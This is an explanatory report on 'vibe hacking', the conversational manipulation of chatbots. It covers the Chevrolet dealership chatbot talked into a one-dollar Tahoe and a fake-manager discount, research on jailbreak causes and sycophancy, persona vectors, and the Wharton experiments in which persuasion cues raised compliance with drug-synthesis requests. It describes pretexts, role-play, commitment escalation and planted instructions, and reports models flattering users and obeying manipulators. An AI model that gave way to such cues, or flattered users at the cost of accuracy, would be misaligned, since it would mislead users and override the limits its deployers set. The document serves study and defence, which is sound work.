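# Vibe hacking: how users talk generative AI out of its intended behaviour, and who should govern it

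## What vibe hacking means and how a chatbot's behaviour is set

Vibe hacking is the practice of steering a generative AI system away from its intended behaviour through ordinary conversation. Users flatter, joke, claim authority they do not have, tell a cover story, or start with a small request and gradually ask for more. They write no code and exploit no software flaw. Intended behaviour is what the developer or the company deploying the system has trained or instructed it to do, or has said it should do. The press and the AI company Anthropic also use "vibe hacking" to mean using an AI coding agent to commit crimes, and a good deal of writing on the subject confuses the two meanings.

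A harmless case from December 2023 shows the conversational kind. Chevrolet of Watsonville, a car dealership in California, had a website chatbot that ran on OpenAI's ChatGPT. Chris White, a musician and software engineer, noticed the ChatGPT label while looking at cars there. He asked for the least car-related thing he could think of, a piece of computer code, and the chatbot wrote it. Business Insider's *A car dealership added an AI chatbot to its site* (2023) recounted that his screenshots spread and other people began trying to turn the chatbot against the dealer. Chris Bakke, a developer, went furthest. VentureBeat reported that he first told the chatbot to end every answer by declaring it a binding offer, however absurd the question. According to the AI Incident Database's *Chevrolet of Watsonville*, he also got it to agree with any statement. He then offered one dollar for a new Chevrolet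 Tahoe with a list price of $58,195, and the chatbot accepted in the words he had dictated. Business Insider noted that the deal was not legally binding.

Another visitor, the data scientist Colin Fraser, told the same chatbot that he was a manager at the dealership. DailyAI's *Chevy dealer’s chatbot tricked into selling car for $1* (2023) reports that he got it to lower the price of a 2020 Chevrolet Trax from $18,633 to $17,300 and include a restaurant dinner and a weekend at a resort.

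Most of this reached the public as screenshots, which The Autopian's *Chevy Dealer’s AI Chatbot Allegedly Sold A New Tahoe For $1* could not verify. About a day later, The Autopian tried what looked like the same tool on other dealers' sites, and it refused every question unrelated to cars. Firmer evidence comes from Fullpath, the company that sold the chatbot to dealers. Business Insider's reporter saw some of its logs, in which the chatbot often refused such requests. In *What Really Happened When Fullpath’s ChatGPT Chatbot Went Viral*, Aharon Horwitz (2023), who runs Fullpath, counted 3,000 attempts to make the chatbot say "silly things", of which 99% failed and about thirty succeeded. He also counted hundreds of attempts to "hack" it, all of which failed. But Horwitz chose what counted as hacking, and he classed the one-dollar car as silliness, which helps to explain why he found no successful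 hacks. He also had a commercial interest in these figures, since his post ends by offering a free trial.

### How developers set a chatbot's behaviour

Three companies were involved in the Watsonville chatbot. According to The Autopian, OpenAI made the underlying model, Fullpath tuned it for car sales and connected it to dealers' systems, and the dealership put it on its site. General Motors contacted the magazine to stress that the chatbot was a third party's tool and that individual dealers had signed up for it. Developers and deployers can shape a chatbot's behaviour in several ways, some of which constrain it much more reliably than others.

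The developer begins with pretraining, in which a large language model is trained on an enormous quantity of human writing, much of it from the internet, to predict each next fragment of text from the text before it. To do that well, the model has to capture grammar, facts, and the ways people coax, threaten and con one another. LiFO's *«Βλέπω ό,τι χειρότερο έχει γεννήσει η ανθρωπότητα»*, a Greek article that relays reporting by the Guardian, concludes that if words can persuade such a system, they can also fool it. After pretraining alone, a model has no settled habit of refusing, and it continues a recipe or a ransom note in whatever manner the opening lines suggest.

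The next stage is training on human feedback. People compare pairs of answers and mark the better one. The developer trains a second model to predict those choices, then gradually adjusts the first model so that its answers score higher. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes the goal of this stage as a model that is "helpful, harmless, and honest", and says that it also tries to give its models an ideal "assistant" persona. A persona is the character a model is playing at a given moment, and it shapes what the model will do. This training gives the model a tendency to refuse certain requests, not a rule that the software enforces. A refusal becomes very likely when a request resembles those that the raters wanted the model to decline, but less reliably so when the same request is presented in an unfamiliar way.

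The style of a model's training text can affect its behaviour, as can the content. Mackey-Laws (2026), in *Researchers get AI ‘drunk’ to expose new cyber security risks in chatbots*, describes work led from the University of New South Wales in which researchers trained finished language models a little further on chosen examples of drunken text, a process called fine-tuning. The models became more likely to leak secrets and to answer harmful questions. A customer typing into a chat window cannot retrain the model, so the result is not direct evidence about conversation. But it suggests that a model's guardedness is linked to its style, and vibe hacking would depend on that link.

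A company that deploys somebody else's model usually adds a system prompt, standing instructions that the model receives before the user's first message. A car dealer might use it to restrict the model to discussing cars and have it leave prices to the sales staff. The software joins the system prompt, the conversation so far and any documents into one block of text, the context window, and the model computes its answer from the whole block. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (Jha, Anand and colleagues, 2026) describes the same arrangement in AI programming tools, many of which also read an instruction file that guides the whole session. Developers train models to give the system prompt more weight than a user's message, but that weighting is another trained tendency. Bakke's order to end every answer with a binding offer went into the same block of text as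 whatever instructions Fullpath had given its chatbot about cars.

A classifier is a separate model that reads what goes into or comes out of the chatbot and flags or blocks forbidden material. Dnevnik.hr's *Napad koji ne izgleda kao napad*, a Croatian summary of an article in The Verge, explains that a list of banned words, though simpler, does not work because words connected with dangerous activities also appear in journalism, chemistry, medicine and history. A filter strict enough to catch every bad request also rejects harmless requests that look like forbidden ones, which is called over-refusal.

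Finally, companies monitor accounts and traffic over time. At Watsonville, an automated alert flagged an unusual number of visitors, and Fullpath then switched the chatbot off for that dealer. Large developers use more elaborate methods. After the extortion case that opens Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025), the company banned the accounts involved, began building a classifier for that type of activity, added another detection method and shared technical indicators with partners. Training, instructions, filters, monitoring and bans together make up a system's safeguards.

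A jailbreak is any user input that gets a model to do what its safeguards are meant to prevent. In a prompt injection, someone other than the user plants instructions in material the model will read, such as a web page or an email, and the user may never know. A pretext is a false account of who the user is or why they are asking, like Fraser's claim to be a manager.

Researchers often measure how well a jailbreak works by its compliance rate, the share of conversations in which the model does, wholly or partly, what it was meant to refuse. A success rate can look very different when it is calculated per attempt instead. Horwitz counted attempts, and he told Business Insider that people had been "at it for hours". If somebody fails 99 times in one long conversation and then gets the car for a dollar, the success rate is 1% by attempt and 100% by conversation.

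### Two meanings of one term

"Vibe hacking" plays on "vibe coding", a phrase the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy coined in a post on X in February 2025. He meant a way of programming in which a person lets an AI model write the software and forgets "that the code even exists". *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of the research, dates the post to 2 February and reports that it drew about 4.5 million views. It also cites the blogger Simon Willison, who argued the following month that someone who has reviewed, tested and understood every line is not vibe coding, even if a model wrote all of it.

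Jha and colleagues note that "vibe coding" soon covered almost any software that people build by talking to an AI, and that Collins Dictionary made it Word of the Year for 2025. *Good Vibrations?* (2025), a study of programmers' posts and interviews, explains that whoever coins a term can't fix its meaning, because that depends on who uses it and how. "Vibe hacking" took on different meanings within about three months.

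The term "vibe hacking" first drew wide notice as a name for computer break-ins. On 4 June 2025, Dozier (2025), in *What do you think about this???*, forwarded a WIRED article headlined "The Rise of 'Vibe Hacking' Is the Next AI Nightmare" to a mailing list at Auburn University. According to the subheading, victory would go to the hacker "who uses AI to generate code at scale". In this usage, the hacker attacks other people's computers, and "vibe" has Karpathy's sense of relaxed reliance on a model to do the programming. In August, Anthropic defined the phrase similarly, as the use of coding agents "to actively execute operations on victim networks", and credited it to security researchers. This could more plainly be called agent-run cybercrime.

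The term's meaning became unclear almost at once. AFP's *'Vibe hacking' puts chatbots to work for cybercriminals* (2025), a news agency story of 2 September, took up Anthropic's meaning but reported that criminals could apparently "trick" coding chatbots into helping them. A reader could easily think the term referred to tricking the chatbot rather than robbing the victim. Four days later, *Vibe hacking* (2025), a blog post from aivancity, a French school of AI and data, did use it that way, defining it as changing the tone of a conversation so that the model gives more lenient, complacent or biased answers. The post says the term comes from the slang of advanced users but gives no example of that slang.

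iMerit, a company that sells data labelling and model testing, has used the term on a single page for adversarial techniques that exploit a model's tone and subtext, for its own service of testing models against such failures, and for criminals' work with illicit chatbots.

The meanings of vibe hacking keep getting confused partly because of careless reporting, but also because the activities overlap. A criminal who wants a mainstream coding agent to break into a network must first get past its safeguards, and may do so by talking. The extortionist in Anthropic's report wrote a cover story about authorised security testing into a preference file, which programmers ordinarily use to tell the tool how to work. Convective's *AI Guardrails Don't Need to Be Hacked, Just Asked Nicely* summarises an August 2026 analysis in which the security firm Cisco Talos read prompt logs recovered from attackers'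 machines. Talos found no sophisticated encoding; the attackers mostly claimed to have permission. Convective sells guardrails for AI systems and so has an interest in this point, but its summary agrees with Anthropic's account. In such cases, conversational vibe hacking is the first step in agent-run cybercrime. It also happens where no crime is involved, as at Watsonville, and criminals don't need it when an agent's safeguards are weak.

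Government analysts have made a similar distinction without the slang. A threat report by the French state's computer emergency team (CERT-FR, 2026) has separate chapters on attackers' use of generative AI and on attacks on AI systems. It covers the misuse of existing models in the chapter on use, and threats such as poisoned training data in the chapter on attacks.

People were doing this before it was called vibe hacking. IBM's *Social hacking attack risk for AI*, an entry in the company's catalogue of AI risks last updated in July 2025, describes prompts that use social engineering, "such as role-playing or hypothetical scenarios", to persuade a model to produce harmful content. In security, social engineering means getting past a system by deceiving the people who run it, and IBM applies the term to deceiving the model itself. Other writers speak of emotional or psychological jailbreaks.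 IBM's label is probably the most exact of these, though it covers only harmful content and would exclude a case where a user talks a chatbot into offering a cheap car.

### The study that aivancity cites

The most specific claim made for the conversational sense is also the hardest to trace. According to aivancity's post, Anthropic reported in a technical blog post of August 2025 that Claude became more cooperative on ethically sensitive matters when a user's tone was friendly or reassuring. The school writes that Anthropic conceded the weakness was hard to fix and said it was working on "style-agnostic" alignment. A footnote gives a title, *Emerging risks in conversational alignment: vibe hacking and style manipulation*, and an address on Anthropic's website.

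Searches for that title lead only to copies of aivancity's own post. Anthropic's threat report of August 2025 does discuss vibe hacking, but it concerns another subject. Its table of contents lists cases such as data extortion, North Korean workers who get remote jobs by fraud, ransomware for sale and a bot for romance scams, but no study of tone or style. The post's date, company and term match the report, but its findings do not. The simplest explanation is that whoever wrote the post had heard of the report and guessed from the term what it was about.

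The page's source code also contains a link to another article on the school's blog, with a tag that ChatGPT adds to links in its answers. Someone probably copied that link from ChatGPT. This doesn't prove that a chatbot wrote the post, let alone that it made up the footnote, though chatbots do invent plausible references.

Aivancity made the claim, and Anthropic's August 2025 report defines vibe hacking as agent-run cybercrime. It is unconfirmed whether the cited study ever existed or where the footnote's address leads, if anywhere, and companies do withdraw pages. Until someone produces the study, no claim about tone and Claude should rely on it. Other work supports the underlying idea that social cues can loosen a model's restraint, including the Wharton School persuasion research reported in Penn Today's *How basic persuasion can bypass AI safeguards*.

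### Customising, drifting, manipulating

Asking a chatbot for shorter answers, a sterner tutor or a villain's voice for a novel is uncontroversial, and developers build features for it, such as preference files. A workable test of whether a user has only customised the model is whether it still declines what it would have declined before. A villain who only threatens the hero passes this test, but one who recites instructions that the model withholds from everyone else does not. Role-play can therefore be a way round the safeguards, which is why it comes first on IBM's list of manipulative techniques.

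People can also push a model off course without meaning to. In February 2023 a New York Times columnist trying out Microsoft's new Bing chatbot came upon a second persona, Sydney, that broke protocol and behaved like a moody teenager. Fortune (2024) recalled the episode when a delivery company's chatbot called itself useless and its owner the worst firm in the world. Fortune described these chatbots as having gone "off the rails", which doesn't indicate how hard the users were pushing. Many published cases lack this information because a screenshot shows the strange reply but seldom the conversation before it.

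Bakke and Fraser, by contrast, knew what they wanted. Technical attacks, at the far end, use encoded text, strings of characters that a computer has optimised to disrupt the model, poisoned training data, or retraining of the kind tried in New South Wales. These attacks require tools or access that ordinary conversation does not.

From here on, vibe hacking means deliberately steering a chatbot through conversation. This report also covers accidental steering where it helps explain the same weakness, treats customisation as the lower boundary of the term, and uses technical attacks for comparison.

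That lower edge is disputed, partly because the same sentence can be honest or a pretext, and no definition can change that. A nurse who asks about lethal doses and a poisoner who says he is a nurse type the same words, and the model cannot check who either of them is. Libero's *Per ingannare i chatbot bisogna parlare alla loro personalità*, an Italian article on the subject, says the border between a rather insistent chat and an exploit has become very thin. Within a single conversation there may be no border at all, because the difference between the two is a fact about the user.

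Writers also disagree over whether vibe hacking is a kind of jailbreak. aivancity's post distinguishes the two because the vibe hacker does not "explicitly" break the rules and only changes the mood. But the same post says that vibe hacking may produce an answer the model would otherwise have censored. If a jailbreak is anything that gets a model past its safeguards, this counts as one, however gentle the method. The distinction then holds only for milder effects that no safeguard was meant to stop, such as a reply that is more flattering or more slanted than it should have been.

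Whether a chatbot has departed from its intended behaviour depends on whose intentions count. OpenAI built ChatGPT to write code, among other things, and White asked for code without telling a story or applying pressure. The chatbot did what OpenAI intended but not what the dealer intended, and the fault lay with whoever had set its limits. White's request was therefore not vibe hacking, though it started the episode that made the chatbot famous. Horwitz proposed using normal customers' behaviour as the standard and wrote that real shoppers do not behave like this, but White had come to the site because he was thinking of buying a car.

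## Why tone and social cues can change what a model does

The Watsonville chatbot lowered the price of a car after Colin Fraser claimed to manage the dealership, which it could not check. An ordinary program would have asked for a password. Researchers give several reasons why a language model responds to an unproved claim, a compliment or a friendly manner. The model may have learned from human writing how people respond to such things. Developers may have trained it to please by rewarding answers that people like. Its safety training may also conflict with its training to be helpful, and may cover too few of the situations the model encounters. These explanations could all be true, but the evidence for them varies widely in kind and strength.

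### Human patterns in the training text

Developers pretrain models on text in which people often give way to one another. Employees defer to managers, guests return favours, and someone who has agreed to a small request often agrees to a bigger one. A model that has learned these patterns is more likely to reply deferentially when a user's message reads like a manager's.

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) develop a general version of this idea in *The Persona Selection Model*, though they don't claim it is original. They argue that pretraining teaches a model to write many characters, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. They compare the model to an author and the Assistant to one of its characters. Because the model learned about character from human writing, the Assistant shows human habits. For example, when asked why humans crave sugar, Claude Sonnet 4.5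 wrote about "our ancestors" and "our bodies".

Some of Marks and colleagues' best evidence comes from fine-tuning. Researchers trained models to write insecure code in response to simple programming requests, and the models also began to express a desire to harm people. This wider change disappeared when the researchers kept the same code but changed the requests to ask for insecure code. Marks and colleagues reason that slipping a flaw into someone's program suggests a malicious character, while doing so on request suggests only an obedient one. On this view, training examples are evidence about who the Assistant is. A user's tone might be evidence too, though the insecure-code result does not test deference, reciprocity or consistency in particular. The Wharton persuasion experiments do test such cues, but they measure whether the cues work and don't establish why.

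### Training on approval

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or please the user at the expense of accuracy or its rules. Training on human feedback could produce it directly, because raters who favour answers that agree with them would reward agreement.

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) found sycophancy in all five AI assistants they tested, across four kinds of writing task. Existing human ratings also showed that people were more likely to prefer an answer that matched the user's views. Both people and the models that predict their ratings sometimes chose a well-written sycophantic answer over a correct one.

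The best-known failure of this kind followed an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, which OpenAI finished releasing on 25 April 2025. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive acts. OpenAI changed the system prompt late on 27 April and began restoring the earlier version the next day. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

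OpenAI had tested the update on a small number of users before the launch, and they seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and went ahead. If rewarding the model for pleasing users caused the sycophancy, a trial that measured whether users liked the model was badly suited to detecting it. We can't be sure the ratings were the cause, however, because the update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, and OpenAI called its diagnosis an early assessment.

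The research has a similar gap. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) describes the evidence that reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) strengthens sycophancy as mostly observational. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta (2026) then examined the human ratings themselves in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, separating agreement that the user deserved from agreement with a claim that needed correcting. In three collections of ratings, the preferred answer was more often the more agreeable one than the less agreeable one, by 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points. Much of that difference came from cases where the user was right.

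Raters' preferences also differed between collections of ratings. When users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, voters on Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing models, favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points. In a collection that recruited raters from five countries, raters slightly favoured the less agreeable answer. The ratings that go into training therefore don't simply reflect a liking for flattery, although Bhattacharjee and colleagues did not train models on these ratings to test the effect.

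The researchers trained a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, using grades from another AI model in place of human ratings. The grading model followed criteria that Claude Opus had drafted for values such as supportiveness and empathy. The criteria for "social harmony" rewarded answers that avoided "contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". After training on criteria that emphasised 20 such values, the model agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% after training on criteria that emphasised their opposites. The difference is modest, and the researchers had picked 20 values that seemed likely to produce it. Twenty values chosen at random pushed the model in both directions.

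The same team also found that a user's manner affects finished models. They tested 14 models with messages in which an invented user made a doubtful claim. On average, the models agreed inappropriately 34.2% of the time when the user seemed closed to disagreement and 14.0% of the time when the user seemed open to it.

This research supports an explanation of vibe hacking only indirectly. It measures whether a model endorses a mistaken belief or a bad plan, but a model can praise a bad poem and still refuse to reveal a password. The findings apply to vibe hacking only if we assume that the training that makes a model agree too readily also makes it comply too readily, which is a plausible but separate claim.

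### Competing aims and gaps in safety training

An older explanation comes from *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023), which proposed two ways in which safety training fails. One is competing objectives. Developers train a model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and avoid harm, and a user can word a request so that refusing would conflict strongly with the first two. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) uses the same scheme and counts a claimed educational or research purpose as an example. Such a pretext makes a forbidden request look more like the many harmless ones that raters wanted the model to answer.

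The other failure Wei and colleagues describe is mismatched generalisation. Pretraining covers a much wider range of text than safety training, so a model can understand requests in forms it has never learned to refuse. They demonstrated this with encoded text, which GPT-4 and Claude v1.3 could read and act on. A slangy, tearful or very formal request might get through for a similar reason if the safety examples were mostly blunt.

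Wei and colleagues used the two ideas to design new attacks, which succeeded on all 32 harmful requests in a set drawn from OpenAI's and Anthropic's own red-teaming. One attack stopped working when they reversed its instructions, which suggests that the content of the instructions mattered, not just their presence. The models are long out of date, but the reasoning about scale still matters. The researchers argued that larger models would not remove a conflict between training aims, and might widen the gap in coverage by adding abilities that safety training hadn't reached.

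They also suggest that once a model has begun to comply, it is much more likely to continue than to reverse abruptly, because such a reversal would be unusual in the text it learned from. A person who agrees to a small favour and then a large one may want to appear consistent, but a model could show the same pattern without anything resembling that motive.

This explanation is loose. Almost any successful jailbreak can be classed afterwards as a conflict of aims or a gap in coverage, but neither label lets us estimate the chance that the next one will work. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) calls the scheme a prominent hypothesis and states that the reasons for such failures are insufficiently understood.

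### The persona formula

The persona account is easier to turn into numbers. It treats the model's next answer as a mixture of what different personas would do, with each persona weighted by how well it fits the conversation so far:

P(comply) = sum over personas of P(persona | conversation) × P(comply | persona)

The vertical bar means "given". P(persona | conversation) is a persona's weight given everything in the context window, and P(comply | persona) is the chance that this persona would do what the user asks.

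To use invented numbers, suppose a model has only two personas. The cautious one complies with a certain request 5% of the time and the obliging one 80%. Their initial weights are 0.9 and 0.1, so the initial chance of compliance is 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.8, or 12.5%.

The user now adds a friendly remark that is six times as likely to appear in a conversation with the obliging persona as with the cautious one. Under Bayes' rule, the standard method for revising probabilities using new evidence, the obliging persona's weight is multiplied by six, from 0.1 to 0.6, while the cautious persona's stays at 0.9. Dividing both by their total of 1.5, so that they add up to one, gives 0.4 for the obliging persona and 0.6 for the cautious one. The chance of compliance becomes 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.8, or 35%. The increase comes entirely from the change in weights, since neither persona has become more willing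 to comply.

If further remarks of equal strength follow, and each counts as fresh evidence, the figures develop like this:

| Friendly remarks | Cautious weight | Obliging weight | Chance of compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 12.5% |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 35% |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 65% |
| 3 | 0.04 | 0.96 | 77% |

The chance rises steeply in the middle and then levels off, because it cannot exceed the obliging persona's 80%. A remark that fits the cautious persona better would lower the figures again.

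Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) tested a closely related formula in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, mainly on Llama 3.1 8B but also on two other models of similar size. They showed the model up to 128 yes-or-no questions answered as a particular persona, such as a narcissist, would answer them, and then asked it a new one. As the number of examples grew, the model's answers changed slowly, then quickly, and then levelled off, as the formula predicts. After fitting four constants, the researchers predicted results they had set aside. Their predictions correlated with the model's actual behaviour at 0.98, where 1 would be a perfect correlation.

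They also found that each extra example had less effect, so the table probably exaggerates the effect of repeating similar compliments. More importantly, their examples demonstrated the persona directly, while flattery and claimed authority are weaker evidence. They did not estimate how much a friendly remark should count, so the factor of six in the example is only an illustration.

### Evidence from inside models

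The personas in the formula are an assumption. To find out whether anything inside a model corresponds to them, researchers examine its activations, the lists of numbers it computes as it produces each word. A common method is to average the activations over answers that show some trait, then subtract the average over answers that don't. The result is a direction in the model's internal space. Researchers can measure how far the model has moved along this direction, or they can add the direction to its activations to push the model toward the trait, a technique called steering.

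Anthropic's August 2025 work on "persona vectors" found such directions for traits including evil, sycophancy and a tendency to make things up. *Steering at the Source* (2026), which also extracts persona vectors, defines the sycophantic persona as one that puts the user's satisfaction first through praise and agreement. Marks and colleagues report that adding a persona vector produced the corresponding behaviour, and that training data, system prompts and examples within a conversation all shifted the model along the same vectors. This matters for vibe hacking because it suggests that words in a chat can change some of the internal quantities that training changes.

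In *The Assistant Axis* (January 2026), Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, some of them at Anthropic, looked for the Assistant persona in the activations of three openly available models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They asked each model 240 questions in each of 275 roles, using five prompts for every role. They then took the model's average activations when it answered as itself and subtracted its average across the roles. The resulting direction, the assistant axis, has consultants, analysts and reviewers towards one end and ghosts, hermits and bards towards the other.

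The researchers then measured how conversation moved the models. Three other AI systems played the users in 100 conversations of up to 15 turns on each of four subjects. The models stayed close to their usual position during coding and writing help, but drifted well away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI. Practical questions and clearly limited tasks kept a model near the Assistant end, while emotional confessions and demands that it reflect on its own nature moved it away. The models drifted even though the simulated users were not trying to jailbreak them.

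Lu and colleagues gave Qwen a role in one turn and asked a harmful question in the next. The further the role moved the model from the Assistant, the more often it answered harmfully, with correlations of about 0.4 to 0.5. But distance alone did not determine the answers. "Angel" and "demon" lay at a similar distance from the Assistant, yet the model gave more harmful answers as the demon. The axis measures how far a model has moved from its default character but misses much about the character it has adopted.

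The most informative experiment held the models in place. The researchers used a method they call activation capping, which changes the activations h at selected layers of the model:

h ← h − v × min(h·v − τ, 0)

Here v is the assistant axis, h·v is the model's position along it, and τ is a minimum. The formula changes nothing unless the position falls below the minimum, in which case it adds just enough of v to raise it to the minimum. The researchers set the minimum near the model's typical position when it answers as the Assistant.

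The researchers tested capping on Qwen and Llama with 1,100 prompts that combined a harmful question with an instruction to play someone likely to answer it. Without capping, these prompts drew harmful answers between 65% and 89% of the time across the three models, compared with less than 5% for the questions alone. Capping reduced the rate of harmful answers by nearly 60% without lowering the models' overall performance on tests of knowledge, mathematics, instruction-following and emotional intelligence. In a separate conversation, a simulated user in distress withdrew from other people, and Qwen encouraged the withdrawal. With capping, Qwen still offered support but suggested human contact.

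This is stronger evidence than a correlation because the researchers changed the model's internal position and its behaviour changed too. But a large minority of the harmful answers remained, so either the cap was too loose or something besides this axis contributed to them. The three models were also much less capable than the best available, none used step-by-step reasoning, and no human users took part.

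### Learning within a conversation

Each turn of a chat adds text to the model's context window, and earlier turns act as examples for later ones. Researchers call this in-context learning. Bigelow and colleagues contrast it with in-weights learning, in which training adjusts the model's weights, billions of numbers that do not change during a chat. Once a chatbot has ended one reply with a phrase that Chris Bakke dictated, the context window contains both his instruction to use the phrase and an example of the chatbot using it.

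The relative influence of earlier turns and the latest one is less clear. In Bigelow and colleagues' experiments, the examples all pointed the same way, and their influence accumulated. Lu and colleagues studied more varied conversations and found that the most recent user message explained between 53% and 77% of the variation in a model's position on the assistant axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. They conclude that the position depends mostly on what the user has just written, though that message also depends on what came before.

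The effect can wear off quickly. In one of their conversations, a prompt cast Qwen as a broker of inside information, and it gave unethical advice. A series of ordinary requests for explanations then brought it back towards the Assistant, and it refused the next harmful question in half of the repeated runs. At least for these models, this fits better with the idea that a model keeps recalculating which character suits the text in front of it than with the idea that a user gradually wears down its resistance.

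Memory features can carry a social cue into a new conversation without retraining. Many assistants store facts about a user and insert them into the context window. Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a one-paragraph profile of the user directly before the question, and inappropriate agreement rose by about 7 percentage points on average across the 14 models they tested. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else made little difference. When the researchers put a long passage of unrelated science and mathematics between the profile and the question, the increase shrank to 2.4 points.

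Retraining, by contrast, can change a model's behaviour for everybody, because the developer uses collected conversations or ratings to adjust the weights. This happened after OpenAI added users' thumbs-up ratings to the training of GPT-4o. Fraser's claim to be a manager affected the conversation in which he made it, but it could have affected other customers' conversations only if someone had later used the exchange for training.

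### Telling the explanations apart

If models reproduce human patterns from text, they should respond to social cues straight after pretraining, before anyone has rated their answers. Some cues, perhaps a stern inspector's manner, should also make them more guarded. Lu and colleagues took two models that had only been pretrained, steered them towards the Assistant and had them complete sentences about their jobs. The models increasingly described themselves as therapists, consultants and the like. So the human characters behind the Assistant seem to exist before feedback training begins, which is part of what the prediction requires, but the experiment did not test social cues.

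If training on approval is responsible, the effect should grow as that training proceeds and shrink when the developer changes the reward. It should also depend more on what users seem to want than on who they claim to be, so a rude user who won't accept disagreement might be as successful as a charming one. The high rate of agreement with users who seemed closed to disagreement fits this prediction, but it also fits the persona account, since overbearing people in novels and forum threads often get placating replies.

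Gaps in safety training should let through any unfamiliar form of request, whether or not it has social content. Encoded text contains no flattery and claims no authority, so its success against GPT-4 and Claude v1.3 favours this explanation over the others. Marks and colleagues acknowledge that the persona account has similar trouble with strings of near-gibberish found by computer search, which can also make models comply. They suggest that such strings exploit faults in the model and disrupt its portrayal of the Assistant. They may be right, but the persona account becomes harder to refute if every case that doesn't fit counts as a fault. Gaps in training, however, don't explain why a warm request would work better than a cold one that is just as unusual.

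A fairer test would give one model the same social cues after pretraining, after feedback training and after safety training, and compare the effects with those of equally unusual wording that has no social content. Outside researchers could run part of this test on Gemma 2, whose pretrained and finished versions are both public.

Saying that a user persuaded the model is a fair description of its behaviour, since the model refused, received a reason and then complied. It may even help in guessing which approaches will work. But all the explanations above fit that behaviour, so the word "persuaded" doesn't help to choose between them. It also suggests a change of mind that outlasts the conversation, whereas a new conversation without stored memories starts from the same weights and very probably the same refusal. And when Lu and colleagues replayed conversations with the activations capped,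 the models answered differently even though the user messages were identical.

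## Controlled experiments with persuasion techniques

A language model can answer the same message differently each time, so a single success like Fraser's cheaper Trax doesn't show that his claim to be a manager worked. The chatbot might have given anyone that price. Researchers therefore send a model the same request many times, with and without a social cue, and compare how often it complies. The difference between the two rates measures the effect of that wording of the cue but doesn't explain why it occurs.

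A team at the Wharton School of the University of Pennsylvania has run the best-known experiments of this kind. They tested seven principles that Robert Cialdini, a psychologist at Arizona State University, uses to explain why people say yes. People defer to experts and officials (authority), try to act consistently with what they have already said or done (commitment), favour those who praise or resemble them (liking), and return favours (reciprocity). They also value things more when time or supply is short (scarcity), follow what similar people do (social proof), and go easier on members of their own group (unity). Cialdini's evidence concerns humans. In a 1966 experiment that the Wharton team cites, nurses followed improper medical orders more often when the caller claimed to be a doctor.

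### The 2026 Wharton experiment

*Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, *PNAS*, May 2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5 mini and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. The researchers switched on each model's reasoning, which makes it write out intermediate steps before answering. Cialdini is one of the paper's seven authors.

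Every conversation asked for help in making a regulated substance. The researchers took candidates from the US federal drug schedules and a Drug Enforcement Administration list of regulated chemicals, grouped them by type and tested each one in a pilot. They kept only substances for which the models sometimes refused and sometimes complied, then drew one from each of six groups: anabolic steroids, opioids, stimulants, barbiturates, benzodiazepines and precursor chemicals. This filter makes sense because a cue can't raise a compliance rate that is already 100%, but it means that the rates below don't describe how often these models help with drug synthesis in general. The results also don't cover requests that the models firmly refuse.

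For each principle, the researchers wrote two prompts. The treatment prompt contained the social cue, while the control prompt had a similar length, tone and context but left the cue out. In the pair for unity, for example, a relative makes the request in the treatment and a stranger makes it in the control. They ran every combination 500 times:

3 models × 6 substances × 7 principles × 2 prompts × 500 runs = 126,000 conversations

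Newer models often hedge, so the researchers scored each answer on three levels. A refusal counted as no compliance. Partial compliance meant that the model named reagents but withheld key details such as quantities or temperatures, and full compliance meant a substantive procedure that included them. Another language model did the scoring. Two people independently rated a sample of 70 conversations (Dolan, 2026, *Human psychology tricks can bypass AI safety guardrails*), and the correlation between human and machine scores was about 0.73. This correlation indicates that people and the scoring model ranked the answers similarly. It would not reveal whether the scoring model rated everything too generously, although such a bias would probably raise the treatment and control rates alike.

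The published compliance rates combine partial and full answers:

| Principle | Cue in the treatment prompt | Control | Treatment | Rise in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | A famous expert makes the request | 25% | 35% | 10 |
| Commitment | The model has already answered a milder, related request | 47% | 83% | 36 |
| Liking | The user praises the model | 19% | 26% | 7 |
| Reciprocity | The user has taken trouble to help the model | 24% | 31% | 7 |
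| Scarcity | Time is about to run out | 54% | 63% | 9 |
| Social proof | Other people commonly do the same | 57% | 76% | 19 |
| Unity | A family member makes the request | 23% | 45% | 22 |
| All seven | | 35.3% | 51.3% | 16 |

Compliance rose in all 21 combinations of model and principle, and 19 of the rises were statistically significant. Each comparison used 3,000 treatment conversations and 3,000 controls. With samples that large, a rise of two or three percentage points is significant if every conversation is counted as independent, so the 19 significant results are little evidence of how large the effect is.

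The size of the effect varied by model. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026) reports that a commitment cue raised compliance from 32.7% to 65.8% on GPT-5 mini. Since each model contributed the same number of conversations, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash must together have averaged about 54% without the cue and 92% with it.

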